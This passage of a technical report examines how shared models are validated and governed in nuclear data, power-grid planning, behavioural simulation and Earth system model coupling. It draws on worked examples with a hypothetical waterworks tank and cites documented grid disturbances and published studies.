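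Two errors can cancel each other out, and nuclear engineers call these compensating errors. Suppose both flow meters at the waterworks read 10 percent low. When 5 m³/h flows into the tank and 5 m³/h flows out, the model uses 4.5 m³/h for each and correctly predicts a steady level. If a 4-hour power cut then stops the inflow, the model predicts that the tank will lose 18 m³, but it actually loses 20 m³.

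In an invented example, a 1 percent rise in the fission cross section raises a benchmark's k by 600 pcm, and a 1 percent rise in scattering raises it by 300. The library's fission value is 1 percent too high and its scattering value 2 percent too low, so the errors of +600 and −600 pcm cancel and the calculated k is correct. In the storage rack, fission has the same effect, but a 1 percent rise in scattering raises k by only 100 pcm. The errors there are +600 and −200, so the calculated k is 400 pcm too high. If the library gives independent uncertainties of 1 percent for fission and 2 percent for scattering, c_k is about 0.89, so the benchmark looks nearly similar enough to use. The error in the rack is on the safe side, but if both cross-section errors had the opposite sign, the rack would be closer to critical than calculated.

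Jezebel, a nearly bare sphere of plutonium at Los Alamos, is a standard test for plutonium data. *Nuclear Data Needs and Capabilities for Applications* (2015) describes how Eric Bauge replaced the parts of a French plutonium evaluation one by one with their American counterparts. Both complete evaluations gave the same k for Jezebel, but the mixtures in between gave substantially different values. The two evaluations had therefore reached the same k for different reasons, and at most one of them could be right about the details. Hutchinson, Neudecker and Little (2024), in *EUCLID Project Summary*, found the same thing with two later libraries, ENDF/B-VIII.0 and JEFF-3.3.

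One cause is tuning. Near the end of the work on ENDF/B-VIII.1, evaluators raised the number of neutrons per plutonium fission by up to 0.1 percent at some energies to make the calculated k for Jezebel exactly right. The change raised k by about 20 pcm and was well within the uncertainty of about 0.5 percent. They had also tuned the previous release to Jezebel, but to a description of the experiment that the benchmark's reviewers have since revised. Jezebel's better score in the new release is therefore mostly due to the revised description and is hardly evidence that the data improved.

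Users have complained that the evaluators don't fully document such changes. An analyst who doesn't know which benchmarks the evaluators tuned to may treat those benchmarks as independent evidence. In 2021 CSEWG debated whether to offer an untuned general library alongside others fitted to benchmarks by a published algorithm. More than two-thirds of those voting preferred not to make fitted libraries for this release. They had reasonable grounds, since a library fitted to certain assemblies may be valid only for systems like them, and no existing tool could handle every kind of experiment. But a hand-tuned library may also be valid only for systems like those it was tuned to, and hand tuning leaves less of a record.

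It also makes the stated uncertainties hard to interpret. According to the covariances in ENDF/B-VIII.1, the calculated k of fast plutonium benchmarks should be uncertain by about 1,000 pcm, but the ratio of calculated to measured k varied by only 133 pcm over 12 such benchmarks. Even so, recent measurements suggest that the data are not much better than their stated uncertainties. Neudecker (2026) reports that results from the new fission detector differ from ENDF/B-VIII.1 by more than 1.5 percent, and that adopting them would raise the calculated k of Jezebel by more than 1,000 pcm. Nobody has found the physical reason for the difference. If the new measurements are right, other plutonium values in the library must be wrong by enough to cancel the error.

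### Experiments that separate the errors

More experiments like Jezebel would not help much, because the same errors would cancel in them too. Researchers need systems that depend on the cross sections in different proportions, and measurements of something other than k. The EUCLID project at Los Alamos set out to design such an experiment for plutonium. Its team used machine learning to search existing benchmarks for signs of compensating errors, then simulated possible designs and chose those that would most shrink the range of plausible combinations of cross-section values.

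Researchers built two arrangements of plutonium plates at a test center in Nevada, a block with 41 kg of plutonium and a slab with 109 kg. They designed one to lose as many neutrons as possible through its surface and the other to lose as few as possible. For both, they measured k and five other quantities, including the energies of escaping neutrons and the relative rates of different reactions in small samples.

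The k measurements constrained fission well. For inelastic scattering, in which a neutron loses some of its energy to the nucleus, measuring k in the block cut the uncertainty by at most 5.2 percent. Measuring the energies of neutrons escaping from the same block cut it by up to 15.6 percent, and all the measurements together cut it by up to 30.6 percent. Jezebel's uncertainty from nuclear data fell from 919 to 342 pcm, but its calculated k moved further from the measured value, from 44 to 121 pcm too low, which is still within the experiment's uncertainty of 130 pcm. A library can therefore become better constrained while agreeing less closely with a particular benchmark.

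The adjusted data are a demonstration, not a new release. Still, *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) reports that the experiment revealed an overestimate of more than 10 percent in one quantity related to scattering. The experiment's follow-on, PARADIGM, combines direct cross-section measurements with criticality experiments for neutrons between 1 and 600 keV, where the data are weaker.

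### Why this works for nuclei

Nuclear data evaluators have advantages that few other modelers share. Their list of quantities is long but stable, and most users need the same ones. All plutonium-239 nuclei have the same properties, which don't change over time, so a capture measurement from 1962 could help change a file released in 2024. Experimenters can rebuild an apparatus or re-examine an old one more closely, as they did with Jezebel. Governments also pay for the laboratories and much of the evaluation.

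Some nuclear data practices would still transfer to other libraries. The record for a component could list which observations set its values and which tested it, so that users don't count the same evidence twice. As with the rabbit-heart model, a pump range set from last year's flow logs would have to be tested against this year's. A good test would also include unusual conditions, such as a long power cut, in which errors that normally cancel would show up in the water level.

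Evaluators of nuclear data can expect old and new measurements to agree eventually, because both describe the same thing. Someone who maintains a shared model of water demand can't assume this, because each town has different customers, and their habits can change after a price rise or a hot summer. Pumps also differ between towns, and one that delivers 6 m³/h today may deliver 4.8 in ten years.

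## Modeling infrastructure and human behavior

A pump wears down over years, but a solar plant's behavior can change in an afternoon when its owner installs new control software. People may even change their habits in response to a system that relies on predictions about them. Grid engineers have shared models of power plants for decades, and they can check those models against what happens in every short circuit. Social scientists also share simulations of people but have fewer chances to test them.

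### How grid operators share models

When a short circuit occurs, nearby power plants react within a fraction of a second. Planners simulate these reactions with dynamic models, which are equations for how a plant's output changes after a disturbance. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees grid reliability in western North America, keeps a library of approved models. Each model is a template that plant owners fill in with their plant's values, and WECC combines the completed models into one master file for regional studies.

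WECC (2026) approves a new template in two stages. First, the proposer writes a specification, consults manufacturers and software companies where possible, and gives committee members 45 days to comment before a vote. Developers then build the model in at least two commercial simulation programs, compare it with data, and run it in a simulation of the whole western grid before a second vote. Using two programs should expose disagreements like those Smith and colleagues found among biology simulators. But the comparison data may come from a manufacturer's own studies, so a model can be approved before anyone has compared it with a real fault.

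Approval is slow. WECC set its priorities for a group of new wind and solar modules in November 2018, then approved two of them in August 2020 and five more by December 2021 (WECC, 2023). Practice also departs from the rules. A WECC procedure allows only approved models in the master file, but an engineer at a January meeting was still going through a list of unapproved ones (WECC, 2026).

Power plants that connect to the grid through inverters, the electronics that convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, are the hardest to model because software determines most of an inverter's behavior and manufacturers rarely publish that software. Generic models imitate the usual controls without the manufacturer's code.

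These models are valid only under certain conditions. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), the generic solar models should perform well when the plant runs at 25 to 100 percent of rated power and the short-circuit ratio is at least 3. This ratio is the power the grid could supply into a short circuit at the connection point, divided by the plant's rated power, so a 100 MW plant needs about 300 MVA. Where the grid is weaker, planners may need the manufacturer's detailed model. WECC's *RES Model Summary Guide* (2021) therefore tells planners to choose a converter model according to the plant's location.

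Until recently, the library had no models of some equipment, such as grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves instead of following the grid's. Du reports that commercial grid simulators had no standard model of these inverters before a project developed the ones WECC has since approved. Grid operators elsewhere also use the library. For example, Northern Ireland's operator, SONI (2025), asks plant owners for parameters for WECC models.

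Operators also need a common way to describe the grid itself. The Common Information Model, a family of international standards, defines classes such as "transformer" and "line segment", their attributes and the connections between them. Companies with different software can use it to exchange network descriptions without agreeing on names each time, and European transmission operators built their exchange format on these standards. Like annotation in biological models, the standards let software identify a number as a line's resistance in ohms, but they do not show whether the number is right.

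### When real plants behaved differently

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in California caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line. The fault disconnected no solar plant, and protective equipment cleared it in about a twentieth of a second, but solar output still fell by 1,178 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid standards, explained the loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). Inverters producing about 700 MW incorrectly measured a frequency below 57 Hz because the voltage was distorted, and they switched off within 10 milliseconds. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Another 450 MW was lost to momentary cessation, in which inverters stop feeding current while the voltage is outside a set range.

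To find the worst case, engineers from NERC, WECC and a California utility then replaced every solar model in the study area with one generic model in which all inverters paused whenever the voltage fell below 90 percent of normal. They found that a single fault could make about 7,200 MW of solar generation pause. This resembles an over-approximation, since real inverters would be unlikely to all behave so badly at once. But the software could not represent the misread frequency that had caused most of the real loss, and widening the parameter ranges could not have made up for that, so the engineers assumed that manufacturers had fixed the problem.

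The same thing happened in Texas on May 9, 2021, when a part failed at a gas plant near Odessa. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) found that solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW. Planners had represented 16 of the 18 affected solar plants with standard library models. Investigators identified nine causes of tripping in this and earlier events. Planners' usual simulations can accurately reproduce only one of these causes, because they advance in quarter-cycle steps and simplify the plants' controls and protections.

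A more detailed kind of simulation can reproduce eight of the nine. The Texas grid operator had detailed models for 15 of the 18 solar plants, but earlier quality tests on them had not revealed the trips either. The models apparently lacked the manufacturers' built-in protections. The operator had also simulated faults of this kind in its quarterly stability studies without predicting the loss.

| Event | Power lost | What started it |
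|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut, August 2016 | 1,178 MW, all solar | Wildfire near a 500 kV line |
| Odessa, May 2021 | 1,340 MW, of which 1,112 MW solar | Failed surge arrester at a gas plant |
| Vincent, March 2024 | 1,046 MW, solar and wind | Substation fault after maintenance |
| Red Butte, May 2024 | 532 MW, solar | Fault on a 345 kV line |
| Windhub, May 2024 | 698 MW, mostly wind and batteries | Broken transformer connection |
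| Post fire, June 2024 | 934 MW, solar, wind and batteries | Wildfire near a 500 kV line |

In its 2024 alert, *Industry Recommendation Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, the regulator NERC counted ten major disturbances since 2016, with a total loss of nearly 15,000 MW. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025), by NERC, WECC, and California's grid operator, CAISO, describes the four events from 2024. In one of them, plant owners had already corrected their inverters' settings, but a firmware update restored the old ones and the plants tripped again. A model that engineers had matched to the corrected plants would have become wrong on the day of the update.

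### What regulators now require

For years NERC relied on voluntary guidelines. Its *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports that plant owners weren't following them and that many didn't have basic equipment data at hand. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from MRO, the reliability body for the Midwest, traces many of the modeling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigor.

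The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered mandatory standards in October 2023, and by July 2025 it had approved rules that require inverter-based plants to record disturbances, stay connected through ordinary faults and investigate unexpected losses. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) added requirements that planners compare their system models with the grid's actual behavior at least every 24 months and that plant owners verify and validate the models they submit. In these rules, "verification" means checking a model against a plant's design documents and settings rather than formal proof. A library shared between grid engineers and proof engineers would have to settle such differences in terminology early.

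Six grid operators objected to an exemption for older plants whose manufacturers no longer support a detailed model. They argued that they can't judge their grids' reliability without one. NERC replied that the owners would have to stress old equipment to build such models, which could endanger the grid, and FERC kept the exemption. The rule on plant models took effect in April 2026, and owners must comply with different parts of it by April 2027 and April 2029 (Texas RE, 2026).

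NERC also publishes a list of models to avoid. The draft *ERO Unacceptable Models List* (2025) has 25 entries, with a reason for each. One is reec_b, the standard electrical-control model for solar plants, which cannot represent momentary cessation, the second-largest cause of the Blue Cut loss. NERC lists unacceptable models because it finds a list of acceptable ones too hard to keep up to date. Anyone may ask for a change to the list, according to NERC's *ERO Approved Criteria for Acceptable Models* (2025), and an owner can still use a listed model by justifying it. Software companies leave the old models in their programs.

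The drawback is that users may take a model's absence from the list as approval. The draft did not include GENTPJ, a common model of conventional generators, although WECC had planned its retirement in January 2022 after engineers repeatedly failed to match it to measurements. The group responsible for the eastern grid's model list did not reclassify it until June 2026. ERAG's *GENTPJ Generator Model reclassified as Not Recommended* (2026) cites a 2017 paper on the model's flaws. Planners may still keep GENTPJ in simulations of the whole eastern grid, but not in studies for connecting new generators. A library that supports safety proofs would have to recall a faulty component much faster.

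### Supply chains and simulated people

Supply chains combine machines with people's decisions. A team led by the start-up HASH, with funding from Ammann's programme at ARIA, interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of models of their processes. Interviews are a good way to learn the structure of a process, such as who must approve a shipment before it leaves, but they are weaker evidence for numbers. For example, a safety proof needs the worst delay at customs, but managers may remember the usual delay better.

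Social scientists often use agent-based models, in which they simulate many individuals who follow rules and observe what happens to the group. A modeler could give each of a town's 1,000 households a rule for watering the garden, such as "water after three dry days, unless the neighbors have stopped", and add up the demand. The modeler doesn't need an equation for total demand, and the model can show effects that averages hide, such as a whole street turning on its sprinklers together.

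The main collection is the CoMSES Model Library, which holds more than a thousand models. Authors can request a peer review, in which a reviewer checks that the code is readable and well documented, and that someone following the instructions can run it. The review doesn't establish that people behave as the model assumes.

Many authors describe their models using the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. Its current version has seven parts: the model's purpose and the patterns it should reproduce; its entities, variables and scales; the order of events; the design concepts, such as how agents learn or sense one another; the starting conditions; the input data; and the submodels. Every description therefore gives the same information in the same place. But the descriptions are written in prose, so two programmers may implement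 the same description differently. A formal library could keep ODD's headings and replace the prose under the submodels with definitions that a computer can check.

Most published agent-based models are not available even as code. Marco Janssen's *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models* (2017) found that only about 10 percent of 2,367 articles published between 1990 and 2014 made their code available. A later count by Janssen and colleagues found that the share had risen but was still under a fifth for articles from 2018. BioModels' curators could often rebuild a missing model from its printed equations, but an agent-based model is harder to rebuild because its results can depend on details as small as the order in which agents act.

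### The Lucas critique

A behavioral model can fit every past observation and still fail when used to make decisions. The economist Robert Lucas argued this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). People's behavior depends partly on what they expect the authorities to do, so a new policy changes the behavior its designers based their forecast on.

Suppose the waterworks' customers draw a steady 5 m³/h on hot days. The operator tries raising the price without warning from 6 to 10 p.m., and demand falls to 4 m³/h for those four hours. In the fitted model, each price rise saves 4 m³, so the operator makes it a permanent rule. Customers now expect the rise and use the 4 m³ between 4 and 6 p.m. instead, which increases demand to 7 m³/h during those two hours and reduces the saving to zero.

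The safety proof also fails, because it assumed that demand never exceeds 5 m³/h, which had been true in every log. Under that assumption, the worst combination of a late pump and a 4-hour power cut leaves 22.5 m³ in the tank. If the cut now runs from 2 to 6 p.m., customers draw 24 m³ instead of 20 m³, and the level falls to 18.5 m³, below the 20 m³ minimum.

Lucas proposed modeling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving their behavior from that. This helps when the modeler gets the preferences right. But Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) tested models of monetary policy for stability and found that some of those built on people's expectations were less stable than simpler models fitted to past data. Models built on preferences and technology therefore still need testing under a change of policy.

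### Language models that imitate people

Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to replace hand-written rules with language models. One of the best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, covering over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. For participants not in the training data, Centaur gave the choice each person made a typical probability of about 64 percent. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments reached about 57 percent, and Llama without the extra training reached about 56 percent. Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data.

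Critics question whether Centaur predicts human behavior for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed that it could recall strings of 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the questions in some tasks with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often kept choosing the answers that had been correct in the original experiments. These tests put the model in conditions its training data didn't cover, as a change of policy would.

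Studies that use language models to imitate specific people have had mixed results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched their answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But in a larger test by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025), which covered 19 studies, the answers of such "digital twins" had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated.

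Predicting groups may be easier than predicting individuals. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the treatment effects in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. This is the best evidence that language models can predict the results of an intervention, and newer models may do better. However, participants in a survey experiment read a text once and answer, whereas the waterworks' customers learned over months how the controller worked and adapted to it. For a safety proof, a language model is more useful for suggesting how people might break an assumption than for showing that they won't.

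### Guarantees without a law of behavior

Even the tank's demand limit of 5 m³/h is an assumption about human behavior. Without a reliable limit on what people will do, a modeler can still obtain a guarantee, but a weaker one.

A modeler could replace the behavioral limit with a physical one. If the pipe leaving the tank can carry at most 12 m³/h, that limit holds whatever the price of water. But customers could then draw water faster than the pump supplies it, as they could under the cautious modeler's limit of 6 m³/h, so a proof can cover only a limited time. If the tank starts at 80 m³ and the pump delivers its minimum of 5.7 m³/h, the tank stays above 20 m³ for about nine and a half hours.

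Another approach is to assume an adversary who chooses the worst behavior at each moment. If each of 1,000 households draws 0.03 m³/h a tenth of the time, independently of the others, average demand is 3 m³/h, and the chance that it exceeds 5 m³/h at a given moment is below one in a billion. If an adversary makes every household draw at once, the flow is 30 m³/h, or as much of that as the pipe can carry. This assumption covers price changes, heat waves and rumors of a shortage, all of which make households act together. The drawback is that the operator must either build for a coincidence that may never happen or accept that some useful controllers cannot be proved safe.

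Expiry dates keep the narrow limit but restrict how long users may rely on it. If customers' habits have a one in 100,000 chance each hour of moving outside the modeled range, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula gives at least 99.3 percent confidence that the guarantee holds over a month, but only about 84 percent over two years, the longest interval that FERC allows between comparisons. Renewing the component monthly helps only if the renewal check would detect such a change. A component should also expire when something relevant happens, such as a firmware update or a new water price.

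Finally, the operator can monitor the assumption while the system runs. Suppose a meter checks demand every 15 minutes, and a battery-powered valve limits the outflow to 5 m³/h as soon as the meter reads more than that. Before the valve acts, customers can draw at most 1.75 m³ more than the model allowed, so the worst case falls from 22.5 to 20.75 m³ and the proof still holds. With a check every half hour, the worst case would be 19 m³ and the proof would fail. The guarantee now depends on the meter and the valve, which engineers can test, instead of on people's habits. But it covers only the water level. If the fire brigade opens its hydrant and needs 9 m³/h, the valve will let through at most 5, so the operator has to decide whether the specification should make an exception for fires.

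## Connecting separately built models in one simulation: Earth system models

A model of a whole town might combine a water network from one author with a power grid from another. Climate scientists have joined separately written models this way for more than thirty years. An Earth system model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land together, and few research centers write every part themselves. For example, the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 combines a British atmosphere model, American ocean and sea ice models, and an Australian land surface model, according to *CMIP6 source id*, the World Climate Research Programme's register for the sixth round of its model comparison project.

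Each of these components divides the globe into its own grid of cells and advances in its own time steps. Coupling software passes data between them while they run.

### One exchange between ocean and atmosphere

Evaporation cools the sea and carries energy into the air. Its rate depends on the temperature of the sea surface, which the ocean model calculates, and on the wind and humidity, which the atmosphere model calculates. The total evaporation in a grid cell also depends on how much of the cell is open water, which the sea ice model calculates. So no single model calculates everything needed to work out the evaporation.

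In the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a separate program called a mediator exchanges data with every component. ESCOMP, the group that hosts CESM's code, explains the steps in its *Introduction* to the mediator. In one common arrangement, the mediator transfers the atmosphere's values to the ocean grid, calculates evaporation there, and transfers the result back to the atmosphere grid as a flux (the energy crossing each square meter per second).

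An atmosphere cell on a coast can contain land, open water and ice, so the mediator averages their fluxes, weighted by area. If a cell is 40 percent land, 50 percent open water and 10 percent ice, and evaporation from these surfaces carries 50, 100 and 10 W/m² of heat respectively, the cell receives 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 71 W/m².

The atmosphere changes faster than the ocean, so the atmosphere model exchanges data more often. In E3SM, the US Department of Energy's Earth system model, it does so 48 times a day. An ocean model that exchanges data less often receives the average flux since its last exchange.

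Averaging can introduce errors where ice is moving. Suppose a cell is all open water for half an hour, with an evaporation flux of 80 W/m². For the next half hour, ice covers half of it, and a cold wind raises the flux from the remaining water to 160 W/m². Averaged over the whole cell, the ocean loses 80 W/m² in both half hours. If the software averages the open-water fraction and the flux separately and then multiplies them, it gets 0.75 × 120 = 90 W/m² instead of 80. ESCOMP therefore tells modelers to multiply first and average afterward.

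The components also have to avoid waiting for each other. If the ocean needs the atmosphere's fluxes before it can run and the atmosphere needs the ocean's temperature, neither can start. The usual solution is to use values from the previous step. The *OASIS3-MCT v6 User Guide* (Valcke, Craig and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model with 4-second steps sends a field every 12 seconds to a model with 6-second steps. For the exchange at 12 seconds, the coupling software uses the values from the step that starts at 8 seconds. There is no previous step at the start of the simulation, so the user supplies a file of initial values.

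ESCOMP considers it generally more important to conserve quantities such as energy than to keep the components synchronized. The lag still causes errors, which Olivier Marti and colleagues (2021) measured in a French climate model. They repeated each coupling interval until the ocean and atmosphere agreed, then compared the result with ordinary lagged runs. The differences were largest around sunrise and sunset, when sunlight changes fastest. This method takes too much computing time for routine simulations, but modelers can use it to measure the error from the lag.

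### Moving energy between two grids

Evaporation carries about 80 W/m² from the Earth's surface into the atmosphere, averaged over the globe. If the transfer between grids loses 1 percent of it, 0.8 W/m² disappears. The climate warms because the planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than it radiates to space, and this imbalance was about 0.9 W/m² in the 2010s. A 1 percent error in one flux could therefore hide most of the warming a modeler wants to study. Over a century, a loss of 0.8 W/m² is enough to change the temperature of the whole ocean by about 0.2 °C.

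Ordinary interpolation can cause such a loss. For example, an ocean model might divide a strip of sea 1,200 km long and 100 km wide into three cells, each 400 km long, with evaporation fluxes of 94, 86 and 60 W/m² from west to east. The average flux is 80 W/m², so the strip gives off 9.60 terawatts (TW). The atmosphere model might divide the same strip into two cells, each 600 km long.

Interpolation estimates the flux at the center of each atmosphere cell from the fluxes at the two nearest ocean cell centers. The center of the western atmosphere cell, at 300 km, is a quarter of the way from the ocean cell center at 200 km to the one at 600 km, so its flux is 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 86 = 92 W/m².

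A conservative transfer instead weights each ocean cell's flux by how much of the atmosphere cell it covers. The western atmosphere cell covers all of the first ocean cell and half of the second, so its flux is (400 × 94 + 200 × 86)/600 = 91.3 W/m².

| Method | Western atmosphere cell | Eastern atmosphere cell | Energy received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation between centers | 92.0 W/m² | 66.5 W/m² | 9.51 TW |
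| Weighting by overlap | 91.3 W/m² | 68.7 W/m² | 9.60 TW |

Interpolation loses 0.09 TW, or 0.75 W/m² over the strip, although both of its fluxes look reasonable. Weighting by overlap conserves energy on any pair of grids that cover the same area. If Aᵢⱼ is the area that ocean cell i shares with atmosphere cell j, and Aⱼ is the area of atmosphere cell j, the transferred flux is Fⱼ = Σᵢ AᵢⱼFᵢ/Aⱼ. Multiplying by Aⱼ and summing over the atmosphere cells gives Σᵢ Fᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. The overlaps of each ocean cell add up to its area, so the total is the energy the ocean gave off. A formal library could contain a single proof of this for all such grids.

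Coasts complicate the calculation because ocean models have no water temperature for land. In an example from ESCOMP, an atmosphere cell covers four equal ocean cells. One is land, and the other three have water at 10 °C. Adding a quarter of each water temperature gives 7.5 °C. Dividing by the share of water, 0.75, gives the correct 10 °C. For a flux, the software must later multiply by the same 0.75 when it merges land and sea, or it will create energy.

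Users can make this mistake through a setting in OASIS. One option divides by the area of the target cell, which conserves the flux but can produce unreasonable local values. Another divides only by the part of the cell that active source cells cover, which gives reasonable values but may not conserve the flux.

Models can use different values for the Earth's radius. If one uses the average radius of 6,371 km and another the equatorial radius of 6,378 km, their values for the Earth's surface area differ by 0.22 percent, which amounts to nearly 0.2 W/m² of evaporation. CESM's mediator corrects each flux by the ratio between a model's own cell areas and the areas the coupling software calculates.

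### What the frameworks require

OASIS requires the least change to existing code. The French research center CERFACS began developing it in 1991, and at least 65 modeling groups now use it. A programmer adds a few calls that declare, send and receive fields, and a separate text file specifies which fields to exchange, how often, and how to transfer them between grids. The guide's sample file adds 273.15 to the sea surface temperature, evidently to convert it from Celsius to kelvin, so whoever writes the file has to know which units both models use.

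The Earth System Modeling Framework (ESMF) requires more restructuring. Programmers split a model into initialize, run and finalize routines and adapt its data to the framework's structures. The National Unified Operational Prediction Capability (NUOPC) adds rules for how components advertise the fields they can supply or need. CESM's mediator follows these rules, so each component needs a thin layer of code, called a cap, between it and the mediator. The mediator matches fields by standard names, but each application has its own dictionary of names, so moving a component to another system may still require renaming its fields.

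The Common Community Physics Package (CCPP) shares smaller parts, namely schemes for processes such as cloud formation and turbulence, which happen on scales too small for the grid. Heinzeller, Bernardet and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Common Community Physics Package (CCPP) Framework v6* that each scheme comes with a machine-readable description of every variable, including its standard name, units and type. When a programmer builds the model, the framework matches these descriptions with the variables the model supplies, converts units and writes the connecting code. This is close to what a library of world models would need, because programmers can find missing inputs before anyone runs a simulation.

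CCPP gets this convenience partly by restricting schemes. Each scheme works on one vertical column of air at a time and can't exchange data with neighboring columns while it calculates a time step. Staff at the Developmental Testbed Center, which leads the project, review each new scheme with its contact person.

Engineers have a more general standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), which more than 230 tools support. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines a packaged model as a ZIP file containing a description of the model's variables and either source code or a compiled program. The importing tool can supply the solver, or it can run a model that includes its own solver and exchange data with it at intervals.

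| Framework | What the component's author supplies | What connects the components |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS | A few calls in the existing code | A library that follows the user's text file |
| ESMF with NUOPC | Separate initialize, run and finalize routines, and a cap | Connectors or a mediator, such as CESM's |
| CCPP | Up to five routines per scheme, with a description of each variable | Code that the framework writes when a programmer builds the model |
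| FMI | A ZIP file with a variable description and code | The importing tool |

FMI leaves the choice of exchange interval to the importing tool, and that choice can change the result. Suppose an engineer packages the waterworks' tank and controller separately and lets them exchange data once an hour. The controller may then detect up to an hour late that the level has reached 45 m³, and customers can draw another 5 m³ in that time. The lowest simulated level falls from 22.5 to 17.5 m³, so the simulation shows a violation that the real waterworks would avoid. A compiled model also hides its equations, so it is unsuitable for a library whose users need to prove things about them.

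Modelica, an equation-based language from the same association, handles connections differently. Its standard library contains mechanical, electrical, thermal and fluid components, which an engineer connects through ports. Where pipes from a pump, a tank and a group of customers meet, the compiler adds equations that set the pressures equal and make the flows sum to zero. This ensures that no water is lost at the joint, regardless of who wrote the components. If the engineer exports the components as separate FMI models, this balance depends on how the importing tool exchanges data between them.

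### NEMO, an ocean for several centers

Some components are so widely used that one group could not easily maintain them alone. According to INSU, the French institute for Earth and space sciences, NEMO (Nucleus for European Modelling of the Ocean) is the ocean component of British, French and Italian climate models. Canada's CanESM5 also uses it. Sharing components also makes climate models less independent of one another than their number suggests.

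The NEMO Consortium's *Governance and Strategy* lists five partners: the UK Met Office, Britain's National Oceanography Centre, the French research agency CNRS, the ocean forecaster Mercator Océan International, and the Italian climate center CMCC. Each commits at least one person-year per year. The consortium sets a development strategy every five years, a steering committee agrees on the annual work plan, and a joint System Team maintains the code and produces the official releases. Outside scientists advise through working groups. This arrangement makes someone responsible for each release, whereas BioModels' contributors and most people who publish agent-based models have no such arrangement.

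Users still choose which version of NEMO to run. The NEMO Consortium now recommends version 5.0.1, but WCRP lists version 3.6 in the Italian and French CMIP6 models and the older 3.4.1 in the Canadian ones, including one with a 2022 release date. Climate centers have good reason to update slowly, since a new version of the ocean model can change the behavior of a climate model they have spent years adjusting.

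### When the physics disagrees

All these interfaces can deliver data in the right form, and some also convert units, but they don't establish that the physics on each side agrees. *NEMS Version 2.0.0*, NOAA's documentation for an older mediator, says that fields with matching names connect automatically, but that developers had checked the physical coupling only for the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice.

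Two quantities can have the same unit but measure different things. The design requirements for Omega, E3SM's new ocean model, include converting "conservative temperature", a measure of seawater's heat content, into the temperature a thermometer would show. Both are in degrees, so checking units alone would not detect a missing conversion.

The best-known disagreement between component models appeared when climate modelers first joined ocean and atmosphere models. Each could look realistic on its own, with the atmosphere model given observed sea temperatures and the ocean model given observed winds and heat fluxes. Once joined, they often drifted away from the present climate because the heat and fresh water that one supplied did not match what the other needed. One cause was badly simulated clouds, which let the wrong amount of sunlight reach the sea.

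In the 1980s, modelers began adding fixed flux corrections to keep the simulated climate from drifting. The corrections could be tens of W/m² in some regions, much more than the roughly 4 W/m² that doubling carbon dioxide adds. By the late 1990s, better components allowed models from the Met Office and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research to run for centuries without flux corrections.

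Smaller drifts remain. Damien Irving and colleagues (2021) looked for them in CMIP6 control runs, which hold greenhouse gases and other outside influences constant. They compared the energy entering at the top of the atmosphere with the heat entering and accumulating in the ocean, and made similar comparisons for water. Many models conserved neither energy nor water. After the researchers subtracted the drift, most models roughly balanced their energy budgets, but none balanced its atmospheric moisture budget. Subtracting drift helps scientists isolate a trend, but a controller that uses the model's current state would still act on the drifted values.

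Modelers can narrow down the source of a fault by replacing a component with recorded data. ESCOMP's *Introduction* to its data components explains that CESM's mediator works the same way whether it is connected to an active ocean or to a program that reads ocean temperatures from files. If an error persists with recorded temperatures, the ocean's response is not needed to produce it. But the interface checks so little that a file of last century's temperatures would connect as smoothly as a working ocean.

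Tuning can also hide errors caused by long time steps. Hui Wan and colleagues (2021) cut the main time steps in E3SM's atmosphere to one-sixth of their length, which should make the calculation more accurate. Cloud cover over parts of the subtropics fell by 20 to 50 percent, and the simulated climate matched observations less well. Earlier adjustments had probably compensated for errors from the long steps, much as evaluators tuned nuclear data to particular experiments. By shortening the steps in one part of the model at a time, the researchers traced much of the change to how often the cloud calculations exchanged data with the rest of the atmosphere. So even when each part works as designed, how often the parts exchange data can change the simulated climate.

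Machine-learned components add to the need for such tests. Version 5 of OASIS added a Python interface, which makes these components easier to connect, but CCPP still accepted only Fortran schemes as of 2023. In 2025, James Duncan and colleagues connected a learned atmosphere model with 6-hour steps to a learned ocean model with 5-day steps. Their system, SamudrACE, remained stable over centuries of simulated time and reproduced El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which requires the ocean and atmosphere to influence each other.

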